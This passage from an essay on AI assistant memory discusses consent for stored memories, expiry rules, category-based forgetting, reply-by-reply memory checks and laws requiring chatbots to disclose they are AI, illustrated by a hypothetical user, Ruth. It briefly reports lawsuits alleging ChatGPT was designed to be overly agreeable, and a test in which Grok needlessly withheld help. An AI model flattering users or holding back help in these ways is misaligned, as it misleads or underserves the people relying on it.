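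Either rule will be wrong about some people. Three-quarters of the eight people who answered agreed. If the 20 silent people would have agreed at the same rate, stopping would remove 15 people who wanted to stay, and carrying on would keep five who wanted to leave. More generally, let *p* be the share of silent people who would agree, *L* the harm of wrongly removing someone and *K* the harm of wrongly keeping them. Carrying on does less harm when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *K*. If *p* is 0.75, carrying on is better unless wrongly keeping someone is more than three times as bad as wrongly removing them.

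Eight answers are far too few to estimate *p* well, and people who don't reply may differ from those who do. Some may not know there is anything to answer. Anderson and colleagues interviewed 13 autistic teenagers in SPARK, a large American study of autism, and found that most didn't know they were in it but were willing to continue once they found out. That suggests a high *p*, though teenagers who agree to an interview about research are probably keener on it than most.

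The harms are easier to judge, and they differ from one memory to another. Ruth would lose hours of work if her glossary were deleted, and keeping it does her almost no harm. She would barely notice if the guess about alcohol were deleted, but the guess could embarrass her if it turned up in the wrong reply. Applying one rule to everything in the assistant's memory would be a mistake.

Biobanks have tried rules between keeping everything and discarding it. Kasperbauer and Halverson (2021), in *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, describe hospitals in a US genetics network that kept the samples of young adults they could not reach but removed the details that identified them. Boston Children's Hospital allows no new research on such samples beyond what it has already shared. Boston's rule is the better model for an assistant. Removing names would help an assistant's user less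 than a research participant, because a memory has to be linked to Ruth to be of any use to her.

When a biobank holds samples given in childhood, many people apparently want it to try to ask again at adulthood, but don't insist that it stop using the samples if nobody replies. Kasperbauer and Halverson cite a Canadian survey of 211 adolescents in which 55% thought it important for a biobank to ask again at adulthood. If it tried and failed to reach them, 54% would let it keep using their samples, as would 47% of their parents. In an American survey of 1,186 adult patients, only 26% objected to continued use after a failed attempt. Still, nearly half of the Canadian adolescents did not accept continued use, so a biobank that continues without a reply cannot assume they agree.

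The table applies the three rules to the registry and to Ruth, assuming she ignores her review in October 2025. The row for the narrowing rule is hypothetical because the registry did not use one.

| Silence rule | The registry's 28 new adults | Ruth's glossary | The guess about alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 26 stay | Stays in use | Stays in use |
| Stop | 6 stay | Goes out of use | Goes out of use |
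| Narrow | 6 stay fully and 20 with limits | Stays in use | Goes out of use until she answers |

Narrowing suits Ruth best, because she keeps what she relies on and an unread message doesn't expose anything sensitive. It depends on the software correctly identifying which notes are sensitive. The assistant should also tell Ruth what it has set aside when she next needs it, or she might ask for a stretching routine and get one that doesn't account for her back.

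These rules apply to uses that someone has already accepted. If Ruth ignores a request to use her memories for advertising, the company should not use them that way, because her silence is not consent.

### Memories that expire

A company can also make items in memory lapse unless something renews them. Android phones do this with permissions, withdrawing an app's access to data such as location if the owner hasn't used the app for a few months. The owner doesn't have to read or answer anything, and can grant access again if she returns to the app.

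*Memory*, a help page for the AI assistant in a business file service, explains that the assistant deletes any memory the user hasn't restated for 12 months. Mentioning the fact in a later conversation restores it. The assistant saves memories by default and doesn't display them in the chat, so the time limit protects people who never open the settings page.

However, restating something is a poor test of whether a person wants it remembered. Ruth turned memory on to avoid repeating herself, and the more reliably the assistant remembers her British spelling, the less reason she has to mention it. After a year the preference would disappear, and she would find out when a client received American spelling.

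Renewing a memory each time the assistant uses it would have the opposite problem. Every email that mentioned Ruth's back would renew the note she would most like to lose. The phone rule avoids this because it depends on what the owner does with the app, not on how often the app collects data.

An assistant could reasonably decide whether to keep using a memory by checking whether the user has returned to the subject. If Ruth hasn't mentioned her former partner for a year, the assistant could stop using the notes about him. Preferences such as spelling could be exempt, since they are harmless and people rarely talk about them. Users could also pin anything they wanted to keep.

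The assistant should set expired notes aside for a while before deleting them. A phone's owner can restore a permission in seconds, but a widow who hasn't been able to talk about her husband for a year could not recreate two years of notes about him. A hacker could still steal the notes while they are set aside, so the company should set a final deletion date and warn the user before it arrives.

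### Limits instead of questions

If so many people ignore requests, a company could send fewer of them and rely on limits that apply to everyone, such as expiry dates and rules that keep certain topics out of memory. These limits protect even people who never read a message, and they don't tire users the way repeated requests do.

The cookie experiment supports this argument well. *Designing Consent* reports that many people dismissed banners without making an explicit choice, so the default applied. Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting people set their privacy preferences once, in the browser, would improve their welfare 150% more than banning manipulative banners. Most of the browser setting's advantage over answering site by site comes from saving time.

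According to Farronato and colleagues, the best banner for consumers accepted cookies when they did nothing, so the experiment does not support strict defaults in particular. The finding comes from a model that estimates what people value from their choices, and a record of someone's illness is more sensitive than most cookies, so it would be a weak argument for remembering health details by default. But it does show that a default can be protective without being what most people want. The Mayo Clinic donors' old restrictions had a similar fault.

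A limit also doesn't show Ruth what the assistant has guessed about her. She needs to see the guess about alcohol to know that it is wrong, and an expiry date might never remove it if she keeps talking about her brother. Companies can also change their defaults, as OpenAI did when it widened what ChatGPT could draw on. Someone who relies on a default has to hear about the change before she can object to it.

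The phone study partly supports both sides. Within a week of getting the means to block app permissions, 15 of the 23 participants blocked some that their phones' original settings had allowed. Stricter settings would have saved them the trouble, and only three people later restored any access. But five others blocked nothing until a message told them what their apps were doing under the existing settings.

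The case for limits is strong for routine matters. Most old notes can expire without bothering anyone, and a company can keep its questions for new uses and for notes that may be wrong or sensitive. It could also let users decide what their silence means. One hospital in the genetics network asked participants aged 13 to 17 to tick a box saying whether it should keep or destroy their samples if it could not reach them later. Ruth could make a similar choice about her glossary and her health notes. The best time to ask her would be at her first review, when she can see what the assistant has collected, rather than in October 2024, when it held only two harmless facts.

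## Choosing what to keep and when to mention it

Letting an assistant keep a fact doesn't settle when it may use that fact. If Ruth decides at her first review that the assistant may keep her health notes, it could still write about her back in an email to a client. *Before Bringing It Up*, the study of memory in AI companions, distinguishes three permissions: to keep information, to use it in a particular context, and to make that use explicit.

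### Keeping, using and mentioning

Suppose Ruth's mother died in February 2025, and Ruth told the assistant because she wanted help with the eulogy. She could reasonably grant any one of the three permissions and refuse the other two.

| Ruth allows | Ruth refuses | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Using, mentioning | Stores the eulogy in case she wants it one day, and otherwise answers as though she had never shared it |
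| Using | Keeping, mentioning | Helps her ask a client for more time without giving the reason, then stores nothing |
| Mentioning | Keeping, silent use | Talks with her about her mother that evening, but doesn't go easier on a translation she asks it to criticize, and stores nothing |

An assistant can't mention a fact without using it, so Ruth's refusal in the last row covers only silent use, where the fact changes a reply without her knowing.

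Most current products don't let users set these permissions separately. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" comes closest. It reduces references to a fact without deleting it, but it doesn't let Ruth choose whether the fact may still shape replies.

### Approving each memory before the assistant stores it

A company could ask users about every item before keeping it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose this in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), after interviewing 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. In their design, the assistant drafts a memory and holds it as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. The assistant stores only approved memories. If new information contradicts an old memory, the assistant points out the conflict and asks what to do. It presents its own conclusions about the user as guesses for the user to confirm.

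Several interviewees wanted something similar. One wanted to decide whether to add each memory after ChatGPT generated it, and another wanted a warning and a chance to refuse before ChatGPT updated an old one. Many had mistaken or vague ideas about how memory worked. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, while others thought ChatGPT remembered by training on their chats. One had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. An approval request would help these people by showing them a real memory when the assistant proposed to keep it.

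This is also a good time to ask about a bereavement. Ruth has just been writing about her mother, so asking whether to remember her mother's death doesn't bring back something she had put out of her mind.

However, Zhang and colleagues did not build or test the design, and they interviewed only people aged 19 to 27. They also warn that more control can mean more mental effort and privacy fatigue. ChatGPT users in the donated data who had any memories would have faced about 32 requests each, and a system that keeps rewriting a profile could generate many more. Ruth would probably get used to the requests and might well start approving memories without reading them.

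Even a careful answer would settle only the first permission. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Eight discussed a control on each message to set whether the assistant remembers it, and four rejected the idea. One said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would be relevant. Another doubted they would use the control, because they rarely noticed when the assistant saved something. Similarly, when Ruth approves a note of her mother's death, she can't list all the later conversations in which it would help or hurt.

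### Rules for whole categories

Ruth could instead make one decision about a whole class of information. *What should AI forget?* describes FENCE, a research prototype from October 2026 that works this way.

To find out which classes matter, the researchers surveyed 146 US adults who had told an AI something and later wished it would forget. They sorted the 179 incidents participants described into 15 categories. Data protection law already singles out some of these, such as health and religious belief. Others are less familiar, including negative self-image, conflicts with friends or coworkers, and admissions of loneliness or shame. Bereavement comes under "adverse life events and traumatic experiences", a category that Anthropic's public description of Claude's sensitive topics does not name.

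The survey can't show how common these wishes are, because it included only people who had experienced one. It also misses anything people never realized an assistant had kept.

FENCE would handle Ruth's eulogy in four steps:

1. During setup, Ruth sees the 15 categories, all of them selected, and clears any that she doesn't want to protect.
2. When she writes about the eulogy, a small language model checks her message against the categories.
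3. A match puts the whole conversation into a state called "Vanishing". The assistant can still help with the eulogy, but nothing from the conversation enters memory. FENCE deletes the conversation after 24 hours, or after three days or a week if she has chosen a longer period.
4. A banner tells her which categories matched. She can switch the conversation to "Protected", which keeps it in her history but out of memory, or to "Normal", which makes it available to memory again.

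The first step lets Ruth make a choice about painful subjects without anyone mentioning hers. The third step could do her real harm, because if she overlooked the banner in her grief, she would lose her draft the next day. "Protected" would be a safer starting point for conversations where people are writing something they need.

FENCE also depends on its model recognizing the categories. The researchers tested several models on 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic, that three people had labeled. The model FENCE uses found 82% of the labels that a majority of the three assigned, and 68% of the labels it applied were correct. A larger commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94%, but its labels were correct no more often. A missed label does no damage if another protected category also matches, as "family" probably would for Ruth's mother. The three people agreed least about adverse life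 events, the category that includes bereavement. For example, they disagreed on whether a severe workplace injury belonged there.

In the main evaluation, 15 people tried FENCE and an otherwise similar system without its category rules. Each worked through the same fictional disclosure in both, during a session of about an hour. Twelve found FENCE's memory behavior easier to understand. FENCE's median trust rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the other system, and its median usability rating was 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5.75. Mental effort was slightly lower with FENCE, but the difference was not statistically significant.

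The comparison also shows how poorly people manage memories once they are saved. In the system without rules, only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memory, although the researchers had asked them to deal with something they didn't want remembered. Seven asked the AI to forget it. One of them tested the AI afterward and didn't believe its claim to have forgotten a phone number, because the number was still visible in the chat.

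*What should AI forget?* concludes that participants did not experience the stronger protection as a loss of useful features, but they had little chance to notice such a loss. The task involved one disclosure that the researchers had told them to treat as unwanted, and they gave their ratings before they could find, weeks later, that they missed a forgotten fact. All 15 had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they were likely to welcome the idea.

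Some of them did foresee problems. One pointed out that a novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, but FENCE could correctly recognize it as trauma and keep it out of memory. The same person had chats that covered months or years of unrelated material, and a single sensitive message would exclude the whole chat. Someone may also want the assistant to remember an allergy but no other health information. FENCE lets users make exceptions only for whole conversations, so Ruth couldn't keep the date of the funeral and leave out the rest.

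### Separate memories for separate parts of life

Separate memories for work and private life would have kept the mention of Ruth's back out of the client email, because the assistant would not have had that note while writing to a client. Rules about which subjects to remember would not have helped if she had allowed health notes.

Six of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed discussed separate personas or sessions. One already used different assistants for business and personal life, and separate instances for separate clients. This participant would rather correct an assistant that had too little information than untangle parts of life it had mixed together. Personas within one assistant had not been enough. The participant had set one up for nutrition, but when they asked about going to dinner with a friend outside that persona, the assistant still said the idea didn't fit the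 diet.

Another participant expected such controls to be overwhelming and was often happy to know less about what the assistant was doing, but wanted a way to make it forget certain health symptoms. Someone can dislike a page of settings and still want control over one or two subjects, so a company could offer separate memories to those who want them and give everyone else a reasonable default.

Taheri and colleagues suggest storing each fact with a record of the context in which the user disclosed it. The assistant would use the fact only in similar contexts unless the user widened its scope. For example, it would use Ruth's bereavement only in conversations about family matters.

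An assistant does need to carry some facts into other conversations, though. Seven of the 12 participants welcomed an assistant that remembered information about their disability or body in later chats, because it saved them from explaining it again. Five had also seen an assistant ignore a physical limitation they had told it about. One, who has muscular dystrophy, mentioned feeling unwell, and the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. The death of Ruth's mother is mostly a private matter, but in the week of the funeral it affects every deadline Ruth has.

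The interviews are useful for understanding why people have certain preferences, but not for estimating how many people share them, because the interviewer proposed most of the designs herself and the participants were unusually experienced with technology.

### Marking what the software concluded

Suppose an assistant records that Ruth's mother died in February 2025, which will always be true. If it also records its inference that Ruth is grieving and that she avoids talking about her family, that inference may be right in March and wrong a year later. Ruth might let the assistant keep the date but not the inference, which she can do only if the two are stored separately.

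*A Life of Its Own* (2026) found that some companion and assistant systems retain only what users have told them, while others also store conclusions about the user and the relationship. Users can't tell from a familiar-sounding reply which kind of system they are using. One system scores each memory for importance and emotion and lets memories fade unless they are important, intense or often recalled. Grief would score highly, so the moment Ruth would most like to leave behind could last longer than a detail she wanted kept. The system also archives faded memories rather than deleting them.

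*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of what it is like to live with such errors. The researchers built PAIR, a companion that helps people manage their emotions, and 19 adults used it for 14 days, for a total of 1,093 sessions. Each evening, a language model condensed what PAIR had learned into at most 150 words, which were supposed to include any corrections.

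Twelve of the 19 participants said PAIR had forgotten something they had told it. Nine said their corrections did not last or that they had eventually given up making them, while six saw their feedback take effect. One participant found that PAIR understood a correction at the time but later lost it. Another had mentioned occasional activities during setup, and PAIR kept treating them as habits. The short summaries may have contributed to the forgetting, but they don't explain why PAIR treated occasional activities as habits.

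Quan and colleagues recommend that every memory show its date and the conversation it came from. They would separate users' statements from the system's interpretations, and passing states from lasting preferences. A correction should also change every summary based on the old version. Users could set conditions on how memories are used. For example, they could limit a disclosure about a problem at work to conversations about that problem, but allow scheduling details to inform advice on sleep.

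PAIR had none of these features, so the study shows the problem but doesn't test the remedy. There is still a good case for marking inferences, because it would take users little effort. Most of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined stayed close to what the user had written, so Ruth could check the marked items first and skim the rest. The assistant could also let temporary states expire sooner. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* thought a week was long enough for an assistant to remember a bad mood.

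### Deciding reply by reply

Even if Ruth chooses carefully what to keep, the assistant still has to decide what to do with it when she sends a message. *Before Bringing It Up* proposes a procedure for this called Reconsider, a set of written instructions that a language model receives along with the user's history and latest message.

The researchers interviewed 14 people who used AI companions or virtual characters. Eight of the interviews focused on memory, and the procedure is based on their themes. One person was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because of a low mood two days earlier. Another's companion interrupted a life-or-death role-play scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. But people also enjoyed being remembered. One liked it when a companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried. The aim is therefore to use only as much history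 as the reply needs to take the message seriously, and sometimes it does need some.

For each stored item, the model makes five checks in order:

1. **Validity.** Is the fact about this user, and is it still true?
2. **Boundary and permission.** Has the user ruled out this use? A ban on mentioning something also covers hints and metaphors.
3. **Marginal value.** Would the reply be worse without it? A similar topic or mood is not enough.
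4. **Present justification.** Is there a reason to use it now?
5. **Scope.** Does the memory support what the reply takes from it? One bad night does not define a personality.

Passing one check doesn't make up for failing another. If Ruth has forbidden a use of a memory, for instance, it doesn't matter how helpful that use would be. The model then handles the memory in one of four ways, which the table shows for four requests Ruth might make.

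| Ruth's request | Handling | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the formulas in an invoice | Ignore | Makes no reference to her mother |
| Plan a family lunch for Mother's Day | Use silently | Avoids ideas that assume her mother will be there |
| Find what she wrote about the garden in the eulogy | Mention | Gives her the passage |
| Help with a card for a friend whose mother has died | Ask first | Asks whether she would like to include anything from her own experience |

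To test Reconsider, the researchers wrote 80 short scenarios based on the interviews. Five models answered each scenario twice, once with a few basic rules and once with the full Reconsider procedure, which produced 400 pairs of replies. Two AI judges compared each pair without being told which reply used Reconsider. GPT-6 Pro chose the Reconsider reply in 36.5% of pairs and the basic one in 21.3%, and chose neither in the rest. Fable 5.1 chose the Reconsider reply in 50.8% and the basic one in 28.0%.

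Only AI judges rated the replies, and they have their own biases. Both judges found a clear improvement for DeepSeek and Gemini, but the results for GPT and Claude were inconclusive.

The memory rules look less important after a follow-up test. Reconsider also includes general advice on conversation, so the researchers compared the full version with a shorter one that left out the memory rules, using two models. For DeepSeek, the net preference for Reconsider had been 41 and 35 points over the basic rules, but it was only 10 and 9 points over the shorter version, so most of the improvement probably came from the general advice. For Claude, the full version led the shorter one by 1 and 6 points. With 80 pairs per model, these margins are too small to establish that the memory rules help at all.

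A model can also hold back too much. In one scenario, a user who was worried about a delayed project and a lease renewal complained of losing sleep over "that thing". Grok's basic reply named both worries and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, Grok replied that it couldn't guess, although the procedure allows a model to name likely candidates. Both judges preferred the basic reply, which spared the user from explaining it all again.

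The scenarios also made the task easier than in real life, because each supplied a short background chosen for that message. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses records of ten real relationships between people and an AI companion. When a reply needed something from the past, supplying it raised the benchmark's content-match score by 0.455. But none of the systems tested decides when to look back, and no detector tested could distinguish messages that needed memory from those that didn't. An assistant following Reconsider would face that problem before it reached the first check.

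### When the question is itself a reminder

When an assistant is unsure whether to mention Ruth's mother, asking first brings her up anyway, even though it seems respectful. One of the Reconsider scenarios shows how easily this happens. A user had finished an exam after two anxious weeks and wanted to celebrate. DeepSeek's basic reply suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which reminded the user of both. Both judges preferred the Reconsider reply, which offered congratulations and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

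Reconsider suggests asking a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the memory. This works for the condolence card, since Ruth has already raised the death of a parent. It works less well for the lunch. If the assistant asks whether it may take "something personal" into account on Mother's Day, Ruth will probably guess what it means, and if she doesn't, she may worry about what it has stored. The researchers offer this kind of question as a design idea and did not test how people react to it.

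Using a remembered fact without mentioning it can also break a boundary. Suppose Ruth has told the assistant not to bring up her mother's death. It obeys, but for a year it also reviews her translations less critically because it considers her fragile. She would have good reason to be angry if she found out. *Before Bringing It Up* argues that a ban on raising a topic does not give a system permission to use it covertly.

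Ignoring the death completely can also cause harm, because the assistant might then suggest that Ruth call her mother on Mother's Day. When people ask an assistant not to mention something, some want it to avoid the subject, which requires using the fact, and others want it to behave as if it had never been told. The assistant can't tell from Ruth's words alone which she means.

The best time to find out is when she makes the request. She has just raised the subject herself, so the assistant can ask whether it should still avoid suggestions that involve her mother, and the question won't remind her of anything new. If she doesn't answer, the narrowing rule applies, and the assistant should use the fact only to avoid a hurtful suggestion.

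If Ruth refuses all use of her mother's death, written instructions can't guarantee that it has no influence. With Reconsider, the model still receives the whole history, even when it is instructed to ignore part of it. The software would have to remove the death from the history before passing it to the model.

Transparency can cause the same problem as asking. One of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing up something from an earlier conversation, which is a sensible request for most memories. But a label reading "your mother's death" under a lunch plan would undo the reply's tact. A neutral label, such as "1 memory used", would let Ruth look if she wanted to.

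Memory reviews could follow the same principle. A list of everything the assistant holds would show Ruth the notes about her mother and her former partner, even if she didn't want to see them that day. The review could instead group such notes under a closed heading like "Family and relationships", with buttons to open, keep or delete the group. Ruth could then delete the notes without rereading them. She might delete the eulogy by mistake this way, so the assistant should keep deleted notes recoverable for a few weeks.

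## Reminding users what the assistant is

A check-in can also include a reminder of what Ruth's assistant is. Some US states already require companies to give AI reminders, which are repeated notices that the user is talking to a machine. An AI reminder doesn't call for a response, so on its own it is a notification, not a check-in.

### What the laws require

New York's companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Its text, State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires a company to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though once a day is enough. The company must repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule is the same for adults and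 children. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires less of companies when the user is an adult. According to a California State Assembly summary, an earlier version would have required reminders for all users, at the start and every three hours. The final text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company to tell an adult that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway. If they don't, an adult who downloads an app described as an AI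 companion might never see a notice.

If a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI. By default, it must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break.

California has already replaced this rule. SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, deletes SB 243's provisions for minors. It instead requires a notice in language suited to a child, which the company must reinforce "periodically during extended interactions", but it sets no interval (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The deletion has no later start date, so for six months California law will apparently not require any repeated reminder for minors.

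Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a chatbot's provider to ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* warns that this exception is limited. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that a later amendment postponed only some of the article's obligations. Providers must inform people by the first interaction at the latest, but the Act sets no schedule for reminding them.

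Ten more US states passed companion laws in 2026. Hawaii's is already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared all twelve state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that each requires some form of disclosure, though some require it only at the outset. Washington's law is among the most demanding. Companies there will have to give a notice at the start of an interaction, then every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

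The table shows the fewest notices someone would see while using a covered chatbot for three and a half hours one evening, months after signing up.

| Law | An adult | A 15-year-old whose age the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | 2 |
| California (SB 243) | 0, unless the chatbot could pass for human | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 0 | 0 |
| Washington, from 2027 | 2 | 4 |

A New Yorker who used a companion every day would get at least 365 notices a year, all with the same message. The risk of habituation is much greater than with Ruth's three messages a year.

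### Who falls outside the laws

New York's definition of a companion depends partly on memory. A system qualifies only if its design simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

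The law would probably exclude Ruth's assistant because its maker sells it as a tool for getting work done, even though she spends three evenings talking to it about her brother's drinking. The exclusion depends on how the company presents the product, although one person may use it for spreadsheets while another confides in it.

SB 243 covers more because it applies to chatbots that are *capable* of meeting someone's social needs and sustaining a relationship. It excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service or productivity, as well as some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots. According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader still and cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow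 uses. Washington's law excludes general virtual assistants. Whether Ruth is entitled to a reminder would therefore depend on where she lives.

The most prominent enforcement action so far relied on older laws. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. The states also allege that it can reinforce delusions. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the suits rest on consumer protection law. Three of the states, Iowa, Idaho and Nebraska, have their own companion laws, but these don't take effect until 2027.

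Reminders would not address the main complaint in these suits, because a chatbot can show a notice every three hours and still be just as flattering in between.

### Do users forget?

Some people don't know that they are talking to software, and there is little to say against telling them clearly. Telling them also matters for consent, because people agree to something as they understand it, and a user who thinks a person is reading their messages has badly misunderstood what the assistant is.

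In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Bores, one of the New York lawmakers behind the rule, argues for repeating the notice because people know a companion is AI but start to treat it as human anyway. He thinks a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for it. That claim about behavior could be wrong even if every user reads every notice.

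An episode from the 1960s gives reason to doubt that reminding users what an assistant is changes how they treat it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Companion users can be in the same position. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) analyzed 582 Reddit posts about Replika, a companion app. Some users felt that their Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after, though people who post on a forum devoted to an app plainly know that it is an app. According to a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is probably not enough to protect people from treating chatbots as human, and even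 better-designed interventions may fail to override such a deep tendency.

In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had participants answer health questions from an animated on-screen interviewer, and told some that a computer was running it and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, worried less about making a good impression and showed sadness more intensely.

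In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) randomly assigned 98 people to have an emotional or a factual conversation with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. The partner was always a person. Talking about emotions helped participants about as much when they thought they were talking to a chatbot as when they thought they were talking to a person.

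Neither experiment tested repeated reminders or included anyone who had used a companion for months. But both are evidence against the idea that people open up to a machine because they have forgotten what it is, and in the first, knowing they were talking to a machine made participants open up more.

Someone using an assistant with persistent memory who reads "You are not talking to a human" may conclude that no human will ever see what she types, and so tell the assistant more. That would be wrong for Gemini, for example, since human reviewers read some of its chats. A better reminder would add that the company stores the conversation and that its staff may read some of it. None of the reminder rules above requires a company to mention this.

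### When a reminder might hurt

The main academic criticism of AI reminders comes from a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and information. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it would be a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. They argue that the reminders could worsen the distress of people already isolated.

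Suppose a man uses an AI companion because he has nobody to talk to. At one in the morning, after three hours of conversation, he sees a notice that the companion is not a person. He already knew that, but the reminder makes him think about having nobody to talk to.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports Campos-Castillo's account of a young person who died by suicide and had expressed, in a final message, a desire to join the chatbot "in its reality". This is a serious warning, but one message cannot show that a reminder contributed to the death. The message does suggest that someone can see a chatbot as belonging to a different reality and remain deeply attached to it, which raises a doubt about the theory behind the laws.

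In their paper, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue for caution and more research. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and expect the risk to depend on what the conversation is about. They want researchers to study how reminders affect the formation of emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026). Until researchers do this, neither the lawmakers nor their critics can say how many people a reminder helps or harms.

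If the right moment for a reminder depends on the subject of the conversation, a three-hour timer is a poor way to choose it. The timer goes off regardless of what the user has just written, and people who talk to a companion for three hours at a stretch may well include the loneliest. The notice at the start of a session is safer because it usually comes before the user brings up anything painful.

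Companies could improve the timing and content of these notices within the law. New York requires a notice at least every three hours, so a company could show one after two and a half hours, when the conversation has turned to a calmer topic such as dinner, and restart the clock. Besides stating that the assistant is an AI, the notice could offer the user something else, such as a way to contact a friend he has mentioned. Software that judges when someone is upset will make mistakes, but a company shouldn't use those mistakes as an excuse to skip the notice.

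### Who has the most to gain

Young children may not know that an AI assistant isn't a person. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI toys by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found that young kids "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". A reminder may therefore be new information to a five-year-old every time. Many five-year-olds can't read, so the reminder would have to be spoken, which is a good reason for SB 1119 to require a format appropriate to a child. The finding is less relevant to a 15-year-old, who probably knows what a chatbot is and may resent the interruption.

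People with dementia also have a strong claim to reminders, because they may forget from one day to the next that the assistant is a program. But a blunt correction could upset a man who thinks he is talking to his daughter, and he may have to hear it every day. An assistant with persistent memory could tell him more kindly that it is a computer program and offer to help him call her. No statute described here requires that, and the standard notice would probably mean little to him.

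Delusions are harder to address. Dohnány et al. propose that chatbots' tendencies and users' cognitive biases can reinforce each other over long interactions, which strengthens harmful beliefs, deepens the apparent relationship and isolates the user. Their framework is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this happens. If it is right, an outside interruption might help by breaking the loop.

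A reminder that the assistant isn't human may not counter a user's delusion. Someone who believes that a conscious being has awakened inside the software and chosen him will agree that he isn't talking to a human. A notice would have to address that belief, for instance by explaining that the program tends to agree with its users and that its agreement isn't evidence that they are right. Even then, a person with a fixed false belief may not give it up.

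Memory can make this worse by carrying the belief into the next conversation. For older teenagers, SB 1119 restricts memory by default unless the company has safeguards, such as controls that stop memory from reinforcing earlier conversations on subjects the company has identified as risky.

Lawmakers have started to regulate what chatbots say about their nature. Washington requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. New York's second chatbot law, signed on October 28, 2026 and effective in January, bans similar output for minors. This approach seems more promising than adding another notice, because a message such as "I missed you all day" contradicts the notice, and users spend far more time reading the companion's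 messages.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also restricts memory severely. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about her health or personal matters in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours earlier. The law covers most general assistants as well as companions. Read literally, it would stop a 16-year-old's homework assistant from remembering that she is dyslexic, so she would have to explain it each time. Many disabled adults value memory because it spares them that repetition. California's version is more flexible because it lets a parent turn on memory, which is off by default for children.

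Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She says this raises questions about where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. An assistant that asks a girl how her exam went could be doing either.

### When the assistant becomes a different one

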